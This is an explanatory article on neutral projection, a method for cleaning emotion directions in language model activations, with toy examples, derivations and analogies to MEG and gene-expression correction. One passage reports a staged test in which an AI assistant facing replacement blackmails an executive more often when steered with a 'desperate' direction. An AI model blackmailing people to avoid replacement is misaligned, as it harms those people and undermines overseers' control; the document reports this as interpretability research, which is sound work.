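# Cleaning concept directions with neutral text: what the projection removes

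## What is a concept direction, and why is it cleaned?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. A concept direction is a vector in the space of those numbers that stands for one concept, such as fear or joy. Researchers use concept directions to measure how strongly a model represents a concept at some point in a text, and to change the model's output by adding the direction to the model's numbers. They usually compute a direction from example texts, and it tends to capture more than the concept, because texts about fear, for example, also differ from other texts in unrelated ways.

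Many researchers therefore clean a direction before they use it. One common way is to find the axes along which the model's numbers vary most on a collection of neutral texts, then delete whatever part of the direction lies along them. In the best-known example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic extracted directions for 171 emotions from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cleaned them all this way (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, April 2026).

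### Activations, directions and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers, and each activation holds 4,608 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream. The stream is a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Later layers take their input from this sum, so changing it at one layer also affects the layers after it.

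The usual way to get a concept direction is the difference of means. Take texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

The concept doesn't have to be an emotion. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) has models answer under an instruction to respond like a strategic planner and again under an instruction not to plan, then subtracts one average from the other.

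The direction $v$ can be used to score tokens or to steer the model. A token's score is the dot product $a \cdot v$, which multiplies the matching entries of the activation $a$ and the direction and adds up the results. A high score is taken to mean that the concept is strongly present. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so that $a$ becomes $a + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

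A toy model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its activations have only two numbers, the first rising with the amount of dialogue in a passage and the second with fear. Stories about frightened people average (4, 3) and other stories average (1, 1), so the fear direction is the difference, (3, 2). Because the frightened stories happened to contain more dialogue, the direction points towards dialogue as well as fear. A calm passage full of dialogue, with activation (4, 0), scores 4×3 + 0×2 = 12, while a terrified passage with no dialogue, at (0, 4), scores only 8. Steering has the same problem, since adding the direction once raises the dialogue number by 3 and the fear number by 2.

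Dialogue is a confound here, meaning a property other than the concept that changes the direction or its scores. In the toy model, the confound is easy to see and can be removed by deleting the first number. Real activations have thousands of unlabeled entries, and a confound can be spread across all of them.

The contents of a concept direction affect how we can interpret experiments that use it. Sofroniew and colleagues used a prompt in which a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose. The two versions differ by one digit, yet in the late layers the score for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose. They also steered an earlier snapshot of the model with the "desperate" direction in a staged test, where an AI assistant about to be replaced learns of an executive's affair. Adding a vector one twentieth as long as a typical activation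 (a strength of 0.05) raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. If the "desperate" direction also contained a lot of something else, it would be much less clear what caused the increase.

### Principal components and projection

The cleaning step needs a way to find axes of variation without labels. Principal component analysis does this for any cloud of points. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most:

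$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \operatorname{Var}(u \cdot a)$$

The second component is the direction of greatest spread among those at right angles to the first, and so on until the dimensions run out. Each component has a variance $\lambda_i$, and the share of the total variance that the first $k$ components explain is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Back in the toy model, let four neutral passages have the activations (1, 1), (7, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 2). They spread widely in the first number and barely in the second. The first component is simply the first axis, (1, 0), with a variance of 4.5 out of a total of 5, so it explains 90%.

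The other ingredient is orthogonal projection. The projection of a vector onto a set of axes is the part of it that lies along them, like the shadow of a stick on the ground. Put the top $k$ components of the neutral activations side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$. Then $U^\top v$ lists how far $v$ extends along each component, and multiplying by $U$ turns that list back into a vector. Subtracting this vector from $v$ gives the cleaned direction:

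$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - UU^\top v = (I - UU^\top)\,v$$

The second form, where $I$ is the identity matrix, appears in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a paper on simulating behaviour in legal settings. The paper uses the same step, then rescales each direction to length one. We can call the whole operation neutral projection and the axes it deletes the neutral components.

In the toy model, neutral projection subtracts (3, 0) from the raw direction (3, 2), leaving (0, 2). The calm passage full of talk now scores 0 and the terrified one still scores 8, so the terrified passage correctly ranks higher.

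### The recipe of Sofroniew and colleagues

Sofroniew and colleagues call their directions "emotion vectors", or "emotion probes" when they use them for scores. They built them as follows.

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 story topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence.
2. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories of about a paragraph for every pairing of topic and emotion, which makes 205,200 stories. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.
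3. They recorded the model's residual stream activations on these stories at each layer and averaged them within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. For each emotion they averaged over its stories, then subtracted the mean over all the emotions. The result is the raw direction.
5. They recorded activations on a set of emotionally neutral transcripts, computed the principal components, and kept as many of the top ones as it took to explain 50% of the variance.
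6. They projected those components out of every emotion vector.

By the end of step 4, the subtraction has already done a fair amount of cleaning. Features that all the stories share, such as being short English fiction by the same author, contribute equally to every average and cancel. Topic should mostly cancel too, since every emotion gets the same 100 topics. Anything that varies with the emotion can remain. If joyful stories had more exclamation marks, or frightened characters were more often alone, the raw directions for joy and fear would partly reflect these differences.

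The directions are built from stories, but the neutral corpus, which supplies the components to delete, consists of dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant for help and gets it. The prompt for these dialogues, which Sofroniew and colleagues print in full in their appendix, specifies a mix of programming tasks, factual questions, work tasks, practical how-to questions and neutral creative tasks such as brainstorming names. It excludes feelings on either side and even pleasantries like "Great question!". Afterwards they changed the speaker labels from "Person" and "AI" to "Human" and "Assistant". The recipe therefore uses variation among task-focused chats to clean story-based directions. This variation may overlap a great deal with variation among the stories, since both kinds of text pass through the same model, but nothing in the construction guarantees it.

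How neutral the dialogues were is also a little uncertain. Their prompt has a slot for a topic, and according to the appendix, the same list of 100 topics seeded both the stories and the dialogues. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid emotionally charged topics entirely, but the list includes an eviction notice and a childhood home about to be demolished. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, also took the list to cover the neutral dialogues, and screened a reconstructed set for emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues describe manually checking ten stories for each of thirty emotions, but they don't describe a similar check of the dialogues.

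### The stated reason, and the gaps

Sofroniew and colleagues justify the step in one sentence. They found that activation along the raw vectors "could sometimes be influenced by confounds unrelated to emotion", and they projected out the neutral components to mitigate this. They do not name the confounds or give an example of a score distorted by one.

According to a footnote, the cleaning step smoothed out some of the fluctuation in scores from one token to the next, and the qualitative findings still held with the raw vectors. The main results, such as the link between desperation and blackmail, should therefore not be a product of the cleaning. This also makes the step look more like a convenience than a necessity. But the footnote covers only qualitative findings, so an effect could be a third larger or smaller with the raw vectors without contradicting it. Sofroniew and colleagues give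 no side-by-side figures for the raw and cleaned vectors.

Sofroniew and colleagues do offer evidence that the cleaned directions track emotion. The scores were generally highest on the parts of a story where a reader would infer the emotion or a character expresses it. The results from the Tylenol prompts also support this. Neither result is much evidence that the cleaning helped, since the raw directions might have done just as well. Sofroniew and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the dataset, even after the projection.

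Anyone who wants to repeat the step has to decide several details for themselves. The prompt for the neutral transcripts is public, but the transcripts and their number are not. Sofroniew and colleagues do not say how many components they deleted, which could be two or two hundred, depending on how evenly the variance spreads over the components. They also do not say whether each point in the neutral analysis was a single token or the average over a whole transcript. This could matter a lot, because averaging removes most of the variation between neighbouring tokens, so the components would reflect differences between whole conversations. Hollowell notes that it is also unclear how the cleaning worked across layers, and chose to clean each layer separately against the same neutral corpus.

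Sofroniew and colleagues don't justify the 50% figure or compare it with 30% or 80%. They do use a 99% threshold in the appendix, where they study "emotion deflection" vectors, which capture an emotion that the context implies but the speaker does not show. They remove the top components of the emotion vectors from these to see what is left without ordinary emotion. This threshold therefore doesn't help us decide how much neutral variance to delete.

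Others have adopted the figure anyway. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies it with 40 neutral stories, *Reading Between The Lines* with 250, and Hollowell with 500 dialogues. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses a more cautious design that keeps raw and cleaned directions as separate conditions.

### Variance and confounds

Filling in all of these missing details would not solve the deeper problem, which is that principal component analysis ranks axes only by variance and uses no information about what counts as a confound. By contrast, in concept erasure, a related family of methods, researchers start from labels for the property they want to remove.

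The toy example worked because the first number tracked only dialogue. Suppose it instead tracked how much is at stake in a passage. Neutral texts would still vary along it, since more is at stake in a question about a tax deadline than in one about the boiling point of water. Frightened stories would also average high on it, but in this case because having something at stake is part of fear. Neutral projection would still turn (3, 2) into (0, 2), but it would now remove part of the concept.

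Cleaning can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving a confound in place. If frightened characters in the stories are usually alone at night, solitude and darkness could easily end up in the fear direction. Both hardly vary in a set of chats about spreadsheets and Python, so the neutral components may not include them, and cleaning would then leave the confound mostly intact. The method's value therefore depends on how much the high-variance directions in neutral text overlap with the confounds in real models.

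## What does the projection do to a direction and its scores?

Neutral projection splits a concept direction into two pieces at right angles and throws one of them away. The discarded piece is the removed part, $r = UU^\top v$, and the piece that stays is the cleaned direction, $c = v - r$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|v\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + \|c\|^2$$

The removed fraction, $f = \|r\|^2 / \|v\|^2$, is the share of the squared length that the deletion takes away. This one number fixes the angle between the raw and the cleaned direction. Since $r$ is perpendicular to $c$, the dot product $v \cdot c$ is just $\|c\|^2$, and so

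$$\cos(v, c) = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|v\|\,\|c\|} = \frac{\|c\|}{\|v\|} = \sqrt{1 - f}$$

In the earlier toy model, the fear direction (3, 2) lost (3, 0), which is 9/13, or 69%, of its squared length. Its cosine with the cleaned direction is 0.55. Hollowell reports that the projection removed 18% of the total squared length of the 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. A direction that lost 18% would have a cosine of 0.91 with its cleaned version. Since the 18% pools all the emotions, some of them may have lost much more.

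Even when the cleaned direction has a cosine of 0.91 with the original, the scores can change far more than the direction does, because the removed part lies along the axes where activations vary most. Suppose the removed part makes up 18% of the direction's squared length, and the variance along it is on average 20 times the variance along the rest. Then the removed part produces about 81% of the variance in the raw scores.

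### Cleaning the direction cleans the activations

The matrix $I - UU^\top$ is symmetric, so it can move from one side of a dot product to the other:

$$a \cdot c = a \cdot (I - UU^\top)\,v = \big((I - UU^\top)\,a\big) \cdot v$$

Scoring with a cleaned direction therefore gives the same result as deleting the neutral components from every activation and scoring with the raw direction. Whatever an activation holds along those components stops counting, including any part of the concept. (Steering has no such symmetry: adding $c$ to an activation leaves the activation's own neutral components in place.)

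The raw score is the sum of two scores, $a \cdot v = a \cdot r + a \cdot c$. On the neutral corpus these two are uncorrelated, because principal components are uncorrelated on the data they come from. Their variances therefore add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \cdot v) = \operatorname{Var}(a \cdot r) + \operatorname{Var}(a \cdot c)$$

The projection never raises the variance of scores on the neutral corpus, and it lowers the variance for almost any direction, including a random one. Rescaling the cleaned direction to its old length doesn't undo this, because the projection deletes the components with the largest variances.

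Sofroniew and colleagues report in a footnote that the projection smoothed out some of the fluctuation between tokens. Their scores came from other texts, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them, but we would still expect some smoothing from the arithmetic. The smoothing is therefore weak evidence that the cleaned directions lie closer to the emotions.

### Bias and score noise

Cleaning might fix two problems with a concept direction. One is bias, where a confound correlates with the concept label and so enters $v$ itself. The toy fear direction was biased because the fear stories contained more dialogue. The other is score noise, where activations vary widely along $v$ for reasons unrelated to the concept, which can happen even when $v$ is unbiased.

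Another toy model, with two numbers per activation, has only score noise. Fear raises both numbers by 1. The topic of the text moves the first number up or down by 10, and other influences move the second number up or down by 1. If frightened and calm stories cover the same topics equally often, the difference of means is (1, 1), which is the true effect of fear. Fear raises the score by 2, but a change of topic can move it by 20. Someone who used these scores to find frightened passages would mostly find passages on particular topics.

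The shared topics in the recipe of Sofroniew and colleagues provide just this balance. To see exactly what cancels, write the average activation for emotion $e$ and topic $t$ as

$$\bar a_{e,t} = m + \alpha_e + \tau_t + \gamma_{e,t}$$

Here $m$ is common to all the stories, $\alpha_e$ is the effect of the emotion, $\tau_t$ is the effect of the topic, and $\gamma_{e,t}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pairing. Averaging over topics and then subtracting the mean over emotions gives

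$$v_e = (\alpha_e - \bar\alpha) + (\bar\gamma_e - \bar\gamma)$$

Both $m$ and the average topic effect $\bar\tau$ have dropped out, and would do so with or without a later neutral projection. The effect of the emotion remains, along with any confound that accompanies the emotion across many topics.

This cancellation happens in the direction, not in the scores. A story about an eviction can still score higher on fear than an equally calm story about a fence if the fear direction isn't perpendicular to the axis that separates the two topics. In a crossed design like this one, the projection therefore has little topic bias to remove from the direction and should mainly reduce noise in the scores. Sofroniew and colleagues report smoother scores, which fits this reading.

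Chance can also put some bias into a balanced design. If single texts have variance $L_i$ along component $i$, the average of $n$ independent texts has an error with variance $L_i / n$ along it. This error is largest along the high-variance axes, which are the ones neutral projection deletes if the neutral corpus shares them. With 1,200 stories per emotion, the standard error is only about 3% of the spread between stories. Hollowell (2026) extended the earlier replication to six Gemma 2 models in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*. For each model, Hollowell repeatedly redrew every emotion's 1,200 stories at random with replacement, recomputed the vectors, and compared the resulting tables of cosines between all 171 emotions. In every model, 95% of the pairs of redrawn tables agreed at 0.9976 or better, where 1 means identical. Sampling error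 is therefore a poor reason to clean vectors built from a corpus of this size.

Other studies that use the projection have more bias to remove. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses nine stories per emotion, so the standard error of each average is a third of the spread between stories. It also describes its raw vector as a plain average over an emotion's stories, which still mixes the emotion with general features of language, so the projection has to remove the common term $m$. Whether the projection can do this depends on whether the principal component analysis subtracts the mean of the neutral texts before it looks for axes. The standard version does, so a feature that every neutral text shares equally has no variance and produces no component. Without that subtraction, the top component would point roughly along the shared mean, and deleting it would remove most of $m$.

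*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* starts from 7,417 comments in GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments that people labelled by emotion. It subtracts the average of the other seven emotions from each emotion's average, so $m$ cancels. But grateful and angry comments cover different mixes of topics, so topic can bias the directions. The projection may be correcting both faults at once.

### When deletion improves detection

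Deleting part of a direction usually removes some signal along with the noise, so whether the cleaned direction detects the concept better depends on which loss is larger. The usual measure is the discriminability index $d'$, which Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied to activations along the difference of means. It divides the gap between the average scores of two groups by the typical spread within a group:

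$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Use the neutral components as coordinates, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two class means along component $i$. The raw direction is the vector of these differences. Now assume that both classes have the same covariance, and that the covariance of the neutral corpus can stand in for it. The components are then uncorrelated within each class, with variances $L_i$. The gap between the average scores is $v \cdot v$, the variance of the scores is $v^\top \Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and so the raw separation is

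$$d'_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i L_i d_i^2}} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{T}}$$

with $S$ for the sum on top and $T$ for the sum under the root. Let $x_j = d_j^2 / S$ be component $j$'s share of the squared length. Deleting component $j$ shrinks the gap to $(1 - x_j)S$ and the variance to $T - L_j d_j^2$. Separation improves if

$$\frac{(1 - x_j)^2 S^2}{T - L_j d_j^2} > \frac{S^2}{T}$$

Multiplying out gives $L_j d_j^2 > x_j(2 - x_j)\,T$. Since $d_j^2 = x_j S$, this becomes

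$$L_j > (2 - x_j)\,\bar L, \qquad \bar L = \frac{T}{S} = \frac{\sum_i L_i d_i^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average variance of the components, weighted by $d_i^2$. Deleting a component that carries very little of the class difference helps only if its variance is more than about twice this average.

In the example with fear and topics, $d = (1, 1)$ and $L = (100, 1)$, since a number that moves up or down by 10 has a variance of 100. The raw separation is $2/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.20. The direction is unbiased, and deleting its first component removes half of its squared length, but the separation rises to 1.00. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random frightened text outscores a random calm one 56% of the time before the deletion and 76% after it.

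Now let $d = (3, 1)$ and $L = (4, 1)$. The first component still has the larger variance, so neutral projection would delete it first, but it also carries 90% of the squared length. The raw separation is $10/\sqrt{37}$, or 1.64, and deletion cuts it to 1.00. The chance of ranking a random pair correctly falls from 88% to 76%. (The best linear weighting of the two numbers would reach about 1.00 in the fear example and 1.80 in this one.)

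Measured against $\bar L$, this case looks like a near miss, since the first component has a variance of 4 and would need 4.07. But $\bar L$ includes the component under test. Comparing it with the weighted average of the other components, $\bar L_{\text{rest}}$, gives an equivalent condition that is easier to read:

$$L_j > \frac{2 - x_j}{1 - x_j}\,\bar L_{\text{rest}}$$

With $x_j = 0.9$, the factor is 11, so the first component would need a variance of 11, but its variance is only 4. In the fear example, the factor is 3 and the actual ratio is 100.

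The same algebra works for a block of components, with the removed fraction $f$ in place of the share $x_j$ and the weighted average variance over the deleted block in place of $L_j$. Hollowell found $f$ to be 18% for Gemma 2 27B, so the average variance of the removed part must be more than 2.2 times that of the kept part to meet the condition. A block can meet the condition even if it contains a component that would have been better left in, because a variance threshold selects components by $L_i$, regardless of $d_i$.

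### The condition in real models

The two models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, are an extreme case. At the layers the study uses, the top neutral component explains 99.74% of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger. Even if the rest of a direction lay entirely along the second component, and that component held all the remaining variance, the ratio of variances would be over 380 in the smaller model and over 110 in the larger. Deletion would then help any direction with less than about 99% of its squared length along the top component. The neutral texts also come from the same set of comments as the emotional ones, so the neutral covariance can more plausibly stand in for the covariance within each emotion.

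The projection raised the measured AUROC, as the condition predicts. AUROC is the chance that a random text with an emotion outscores a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the study, the average over all layers and eight emotions rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger. If the scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, $d'$ would have risen from roughly 0.4 to 1.7.

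The study also trained classifiers to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using all eight emotion scores as inputs. Cleaning the scores did not improve accuracy, which went from 88.66% to 87.99% for the smaller model and from 90.70% to 90.09% for the larger. Score noise would explain this well. If one component dominates the variance, its noise enters all eight scores in fixed proportions, so a classifier with free weights can subtract it out, which is impossible with only one raw score. The tasks differ, since the AUROC concerns emotions and the classifiers predict sentiment, but the results suggest that the raw scores already held the information and that noise obscured it in each score taken alone.

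Braun's results on Llama 2 7B Chat seem to show the same pattern, but they aren't good evidence that score noise was the problem. For 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour, Braun compared activations for answers that match the behaviour with activations for answers that don't. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the two groups overlapped heavily along the difference of means but not at all along the direction found by linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that takes covariance into account. However, Braun fitted that classifier to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and then plotted the same activations. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can separate the points under almost any labelling, including a random one.

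Braun also notes that linear discriminant analysis and the difference of means agree when the classes share a spherical covariance, with the same variance in every direction. The condition for deletion is consistent with this. If all the $L_i$ are equal, no component can exceed $2 - x_j$ times the average, so every deletion that removes part of the signal makes detection worse.

### Where the derivation can mislead

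So far, we have assumed that new texts will also show the class difference $d_j$. Suppose instead that in the example with $d = (3, 1)$ and $L = (4, 1)$, the 3 is entirely bias, because the frightened training stories had more dialogue and the texts to be scored have no such imbalance. The real difference between the classes is then $(0, 1)$. The raw direction separates them by $1/\sqrt{37}$, or 0.16, and deleting the first component raises this to 1.00. When a component holds only bias, deleting it always helps on balanced texts, however small its variance.

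The two versions of this example have the same direction and neutral variances, yet deletion is harmful in one and very useful in the other. A researcher can't distinguish them using the neutral corpus or held-out stories from the original corpus, because those stories have the same imbalance in dialogue. On the held-out stories, deletion would appear to reduce the separation from 1.64 to 1.00. To test whether a cleaned direction has less bias, a researcher needs texts in which the suspected confound is no longer correlated with the concept.

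The covariance assumption can fail too. The neutral dialogues of Sofroniew and colleagues include programming tasks, so they probably vary a lot along an axis that separates code from prose. Short stories hardly vary along it. In the fear example with neutral variances of (100, 1), if the variances within the stories are (1, 1), deletion lowers the separation on stories from 1.41 to 1.00. If the stories had the neutral variances, deletion would raise the separation fivefold.

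### Rescaling, and cleaning many directions at once

After the deletion, *Reading Between The Lines* brings each direction back to length one. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* divides each score by the length of its direction, which has the same effect. Relative to a raw direction of length one, rescaling enlarges everything in the kept part by $1/\sqrt{1 - f}$. This factor, the cosine, and the variance ratio needed for deletion to help all depend only on the removed fraction:

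| Removed fraction | Cosine with raw direction | Enlargement of the kept part | Variance ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 0.91 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 3.16 | 11 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 10 | 101 |

Rescaling the direction after the projection enlarges the signal, any leftover confound and the sampling error by the same factor. If the projection removes 99% of a direction's squared length, the kept part is a tenth as long as the raw direction. An error in the kept part that was 5% of the raw direction's length then becomes 50% of the rescaled direction's length.

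Rescaling a single direction multiplies all its scores by the same number, so $d'$ and the ranking of texts stay the same. Rescaling matters when researchers compare scores between concepts. If two directions of length one lose 20% and 80% of their squared length, their cleaned lengths are 0.89 and 0.45. Without rescaling, the direction that lost more will tend to give smaller scores, making its concept look weaker. *Reading Between The Lines* ranks 23 emotions against each other on held-out stories, and the correct emotion has an average rank of 3.9 with the cleaned, rescaled directions. The paper compares this with the rank of 12 expected by chance, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the cleaning.

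Deleting the same components from a whole set of directions also changes the angles between them. For two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$,

$$\cos(c_1, c_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2 - r_1 \cdot r_2}{\|c_1\|\,\|c_2\|}$$

If the removed parts of two directions point the same way, the projection takes away a similarity between them. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, which drops to −1 when the first number of each is removed. Removing parts that point in opposite ways takes away a difference instead, so the cosine of (3, 1) and (−3, 1) rises from −0.8 to 1.

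Cleaning only one of two directions can also greatly change the cosine between them. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* subtracts the average of four negative emotion directions from the average of four positive ones, and compares the difference with a sentiment direction computed from labelled tweets. Removing the top neutral component from the emotion directions raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.72 in the smaller model and from 0.17 to 0.66 in the larger one.

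Because of these changes, a map of how emotions relate to each other can depend on the cleaning. In a study of six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell built vectors for 171 emotions from the embedding table, the list of fixed vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before any layer runs, and deleted the top three neutral components. Hollowell then compared the first main axis of variation among the emotion vectors with human ratings of pleasantness, and the second with human ratings of arousal, or intensity. In the 2B and 9B models, cleaning raised the correlation with pleasantness from between 0.03 and 0.07 to about 0.5. It lowered the correlation with arousal in all six models, from between 0.19 and 0.33 to between 0.12 and 0.18.

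Pleasantness could jump to first place without the deletion adding any information about it, because principal component analysis puts the largest axis first. Hollowell suggests that general token statistics dominated that axis in the raw vectors, so deleting them could have let pleasantness move up.

Deeper in the network, the cleaning changed much less. At the layer Hollowell analysed in the base 27B model, it raised the vectors' correlation with pleasantness from 0.68 to 0.72 and with arousal from 0.62 to 0.67. Hollowell also fitted a rotation that maps one model's emotion vectors onto another's, and checked whether emotions left out of the fit landed nearest their own counterparts. With raw vectors, 99.4% of emotions did, and with cleaned vectors all of them did, so the raw vectors already held nearly all of the arrangement the models share.

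## When is variation in neutral text a confound?

Neutral projection deletes the axes along which neutral text varies most, whether they hold a confound or part of the concept. It recovers the concept exactly if three assumptions hold:

1. The amount of the concept stays constant across the neutral text.
2. The confounds in the concept texts also vary in the neutral text, by enough to reach the top components.
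3. The direction of the concept is perpendicular to the confounds, and to whatever else varies in neutral text.

Suppose the raw direction is $v = s + bn$, where $s$ is the effect of the concept, $n$ is a unit vector along a confound, and $b$ is the amount of bias. If $n$ lies in the span of the neutral components and $s$ is perpendicular to all of them, the projection removes $bn$ and leaves $s$ as the cleaned direction, however large $b$ was.

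The concept can be present in the neutral text as long as it is constant. Sofroniew and colleagues scored twelve emotional prompts just before the assistant's reply, and the score for "loving" was high on all of them, including one in which someone was breaking into the user's home. They suggest this is because the assistant tends to reply empathetically. If the score were equally high in every neutral dialogue, a standard principal component analysis would subtract it along with the mean, and the projection would remove nothing from the "loving" direction.

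The first two assumptions can each hold or fail, which gives four cases:

| | Varies in neutral text | Constant in neutral text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confound | Deleted, as intended. Angry stories may use shorter sentences, and neutral dialogues differ in sentence length too. | Survives by mistake. Nervous characters wipe their palms, and nobody does so in a chat about spreadsheets. |
| Signal | Deleted by mistake. Some neutral dialogues concern mildly pleasant things and others mildly unpleasant ones. | Survives, as intended. Terrified characters fear for their lives, and no neutral dialogue involves mortal danger. |

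The palms come from real examples. In two of the five "nervous" stories that Sofroniew and colleagues print, the character wipes their palms on their jeans, and a character in a "desperate" story does much the same. The prompt included a request for bodily sensations, which encouraged such details. Whether these gestures are a confound depends on what the direction is used for. They are part of how a person shows fear, but an AI assistant can't make them, so a direction that partly tracks them is a worse measure of fear in an assistant's replies.

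The style of fiction is a similar case. Dialogues between a user and an assistant vary little in how much they read like stories, so the projection would not remove this style. In Sofroniew and colleagues' method, subtracting the mean over all the emotions has already removed the style, but it does not remove the gestures, because they differ from one emotion to another.

### Does neutral text hold the concept constant?

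Neuroscientists have used the same projection since the early 1990s, and they can be much surer that their noise recordings contain no signal. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields of currents in the brain with sensors around the head, which also pick up fields from elsewhere. In signal-space projection, the readings of all the sensors at one moment form a vector, and multiplying it by $I - UU^\top$ removes the interference. According to *The Signal-Space Projection (SSP) Method*, part of the documentation for the MEG software package MNE-CPP, the most common way to find $U$ is to record with the room empty and take the top eigenvectors of the recording's covariance matrix, which are its top principal components.

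A recording of an empty room can't vary with brain activity, because there is none. But the model that represents fear also processes the neutral dialogues, so its activations could still vary with fear even on text meant to be neutral.

There is some evidence that emotion scores vary even when the wording is flat. Changing one digit in the Tylenol prompts changed the "terrified" score. Sofroniew and colleagues also scored 64 activities a model might be asked to do and compared the scores with the model's preferences among them. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important, which the model strongly preferred, through formatting data into tables, to helping defraud elderly people. The correlation between the "blissful" score and preference was 0.71.

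The extreme activities may account for much of that correlation, and the prompt asked the model how it would feel about each activity, so the correlation doesn't show how much pleasantness varies among ordinary tasks. But it would be surprising if a request about an eviction notice and a request for baby names were exactly equally pleasant. The experiment also used cleaned directions, so the projection can't have removed all of the pleasantness.

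Geneticists have tested what happens when the controls aren't neutral. A gene expression study measures the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample, and differences between laboratories or batches can obscure the biological differences. In *Using control genes to correct for unwanted variation in microarray data*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012) proposed estimating this unwanted variation only from negative control genes, which researchers already know are unaffected by the factor they are studying. The simplest version of their method, naive RUV-2, finds the main axes of variation in the control genes and projects them out of all the data.

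Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor...*, tested naive RUV-2 on simulated data with 100 samples and 10,000 genes, of which 100 were true controls. They measured the squared error relative to the same data without the unwanted variation. When the unwanted variation was nearly unrelated to the factor of interest, naive RUV-2 reduced the error from 0.67 to 0.17. When they replaced the controls with genes that respond to the factor of interest, the error rose to 0.74, which is worse than leaving the data uncorrected.

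This is an extreme test, since every bad control carried the signal. A neutral corpus with small differences in pleasantness should do less damage. Geneticists also have independent grounds for choosing their controls. In a study of sex differences in the brain, they can use housekeeping genes, which carry out basic functions in all cells. Nobody has a comparable list of texts on which a language model's representation of pleasantness stays fixed.

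A well-known method for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, uses no controls. In *All-but-the-Top* (2018), Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean vector and then deleted the top principal components of the entire vocabulary, including its emotion words. They suggested deleting about one component per hundred dimensions, so three from 300-dimensional vectors. The processed vectors did better on tests of word similarity, word categorization and sentence similarity. The top components also tracked word frequency, which made them look like noise.

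The deleted components seem to have held more than frequency, though. Raunak, Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of deletion made sentence classification and machine translation worse, and that the amount of variance a component explains doesn't indicate how much grammatical information it holds (*On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, 2020). Hollowell's results on the embedding tables of Gemma 2 models were also mixed. Cleaning strengthened the link with pleasantness in two model sizes but weakened the link with arousal in all of them.

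So a component that contains a confound may also contain other information. Word embeddings are only a rough guide to how much, because they give a word the same vector in every sentence, while an activation deep in a model depends on the context. The components of neutral text in current models need to be examined separately.

### Confounds that neutral text doesn't contain

Even a perfectly neutral recording can miss a confound. MNE-Python's *Background on projectors and projections*, a tutorial for another MEG package, removes three empty-room components from a sample recording. Two large spikes from the subject's heartbeat remain, because an empty room has no heartbeat to record. The remedy is to compute more components from the moments around each heartbeat and project those out too.

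*Signal-space projection method for separating MEG or EEG into components* (Uusitalo and Ilmoniemi, 1997) describes a similar remedy for an experiment in which subjects answer by moving a finger. The researcher first records the finger movement alone, then removes its pattern from the task recording.

For concept directions, this suggests writing texts in which the suspected confound varies and the concept doesn't. To remove gestures from the fear direction, for instance, we could collect calm stories in which characters wipe their hands after cooking or shiver because it is cold. It's hard to be sure this works, because the model might still represent some nervousness when a character shivers.

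Genomics offers a way around the need for neutral material. Some studies measure the same tissue twice, for example in two laboratories. Jacob and colleagues subtract one measurement from the other, so that whatever the tissue itself contributes cancels, and use the differences to estimate the unwanted variation. If all genes serve as controls, their correction becomes

$$Y_{\text{clean}} = Y(I - QQ^\top)$$

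where each row of $Y$ is a sample and the columns of $Q$ are the main axes of variation among the differences. This is neutral projection with pairs in place of a neutral corpus.

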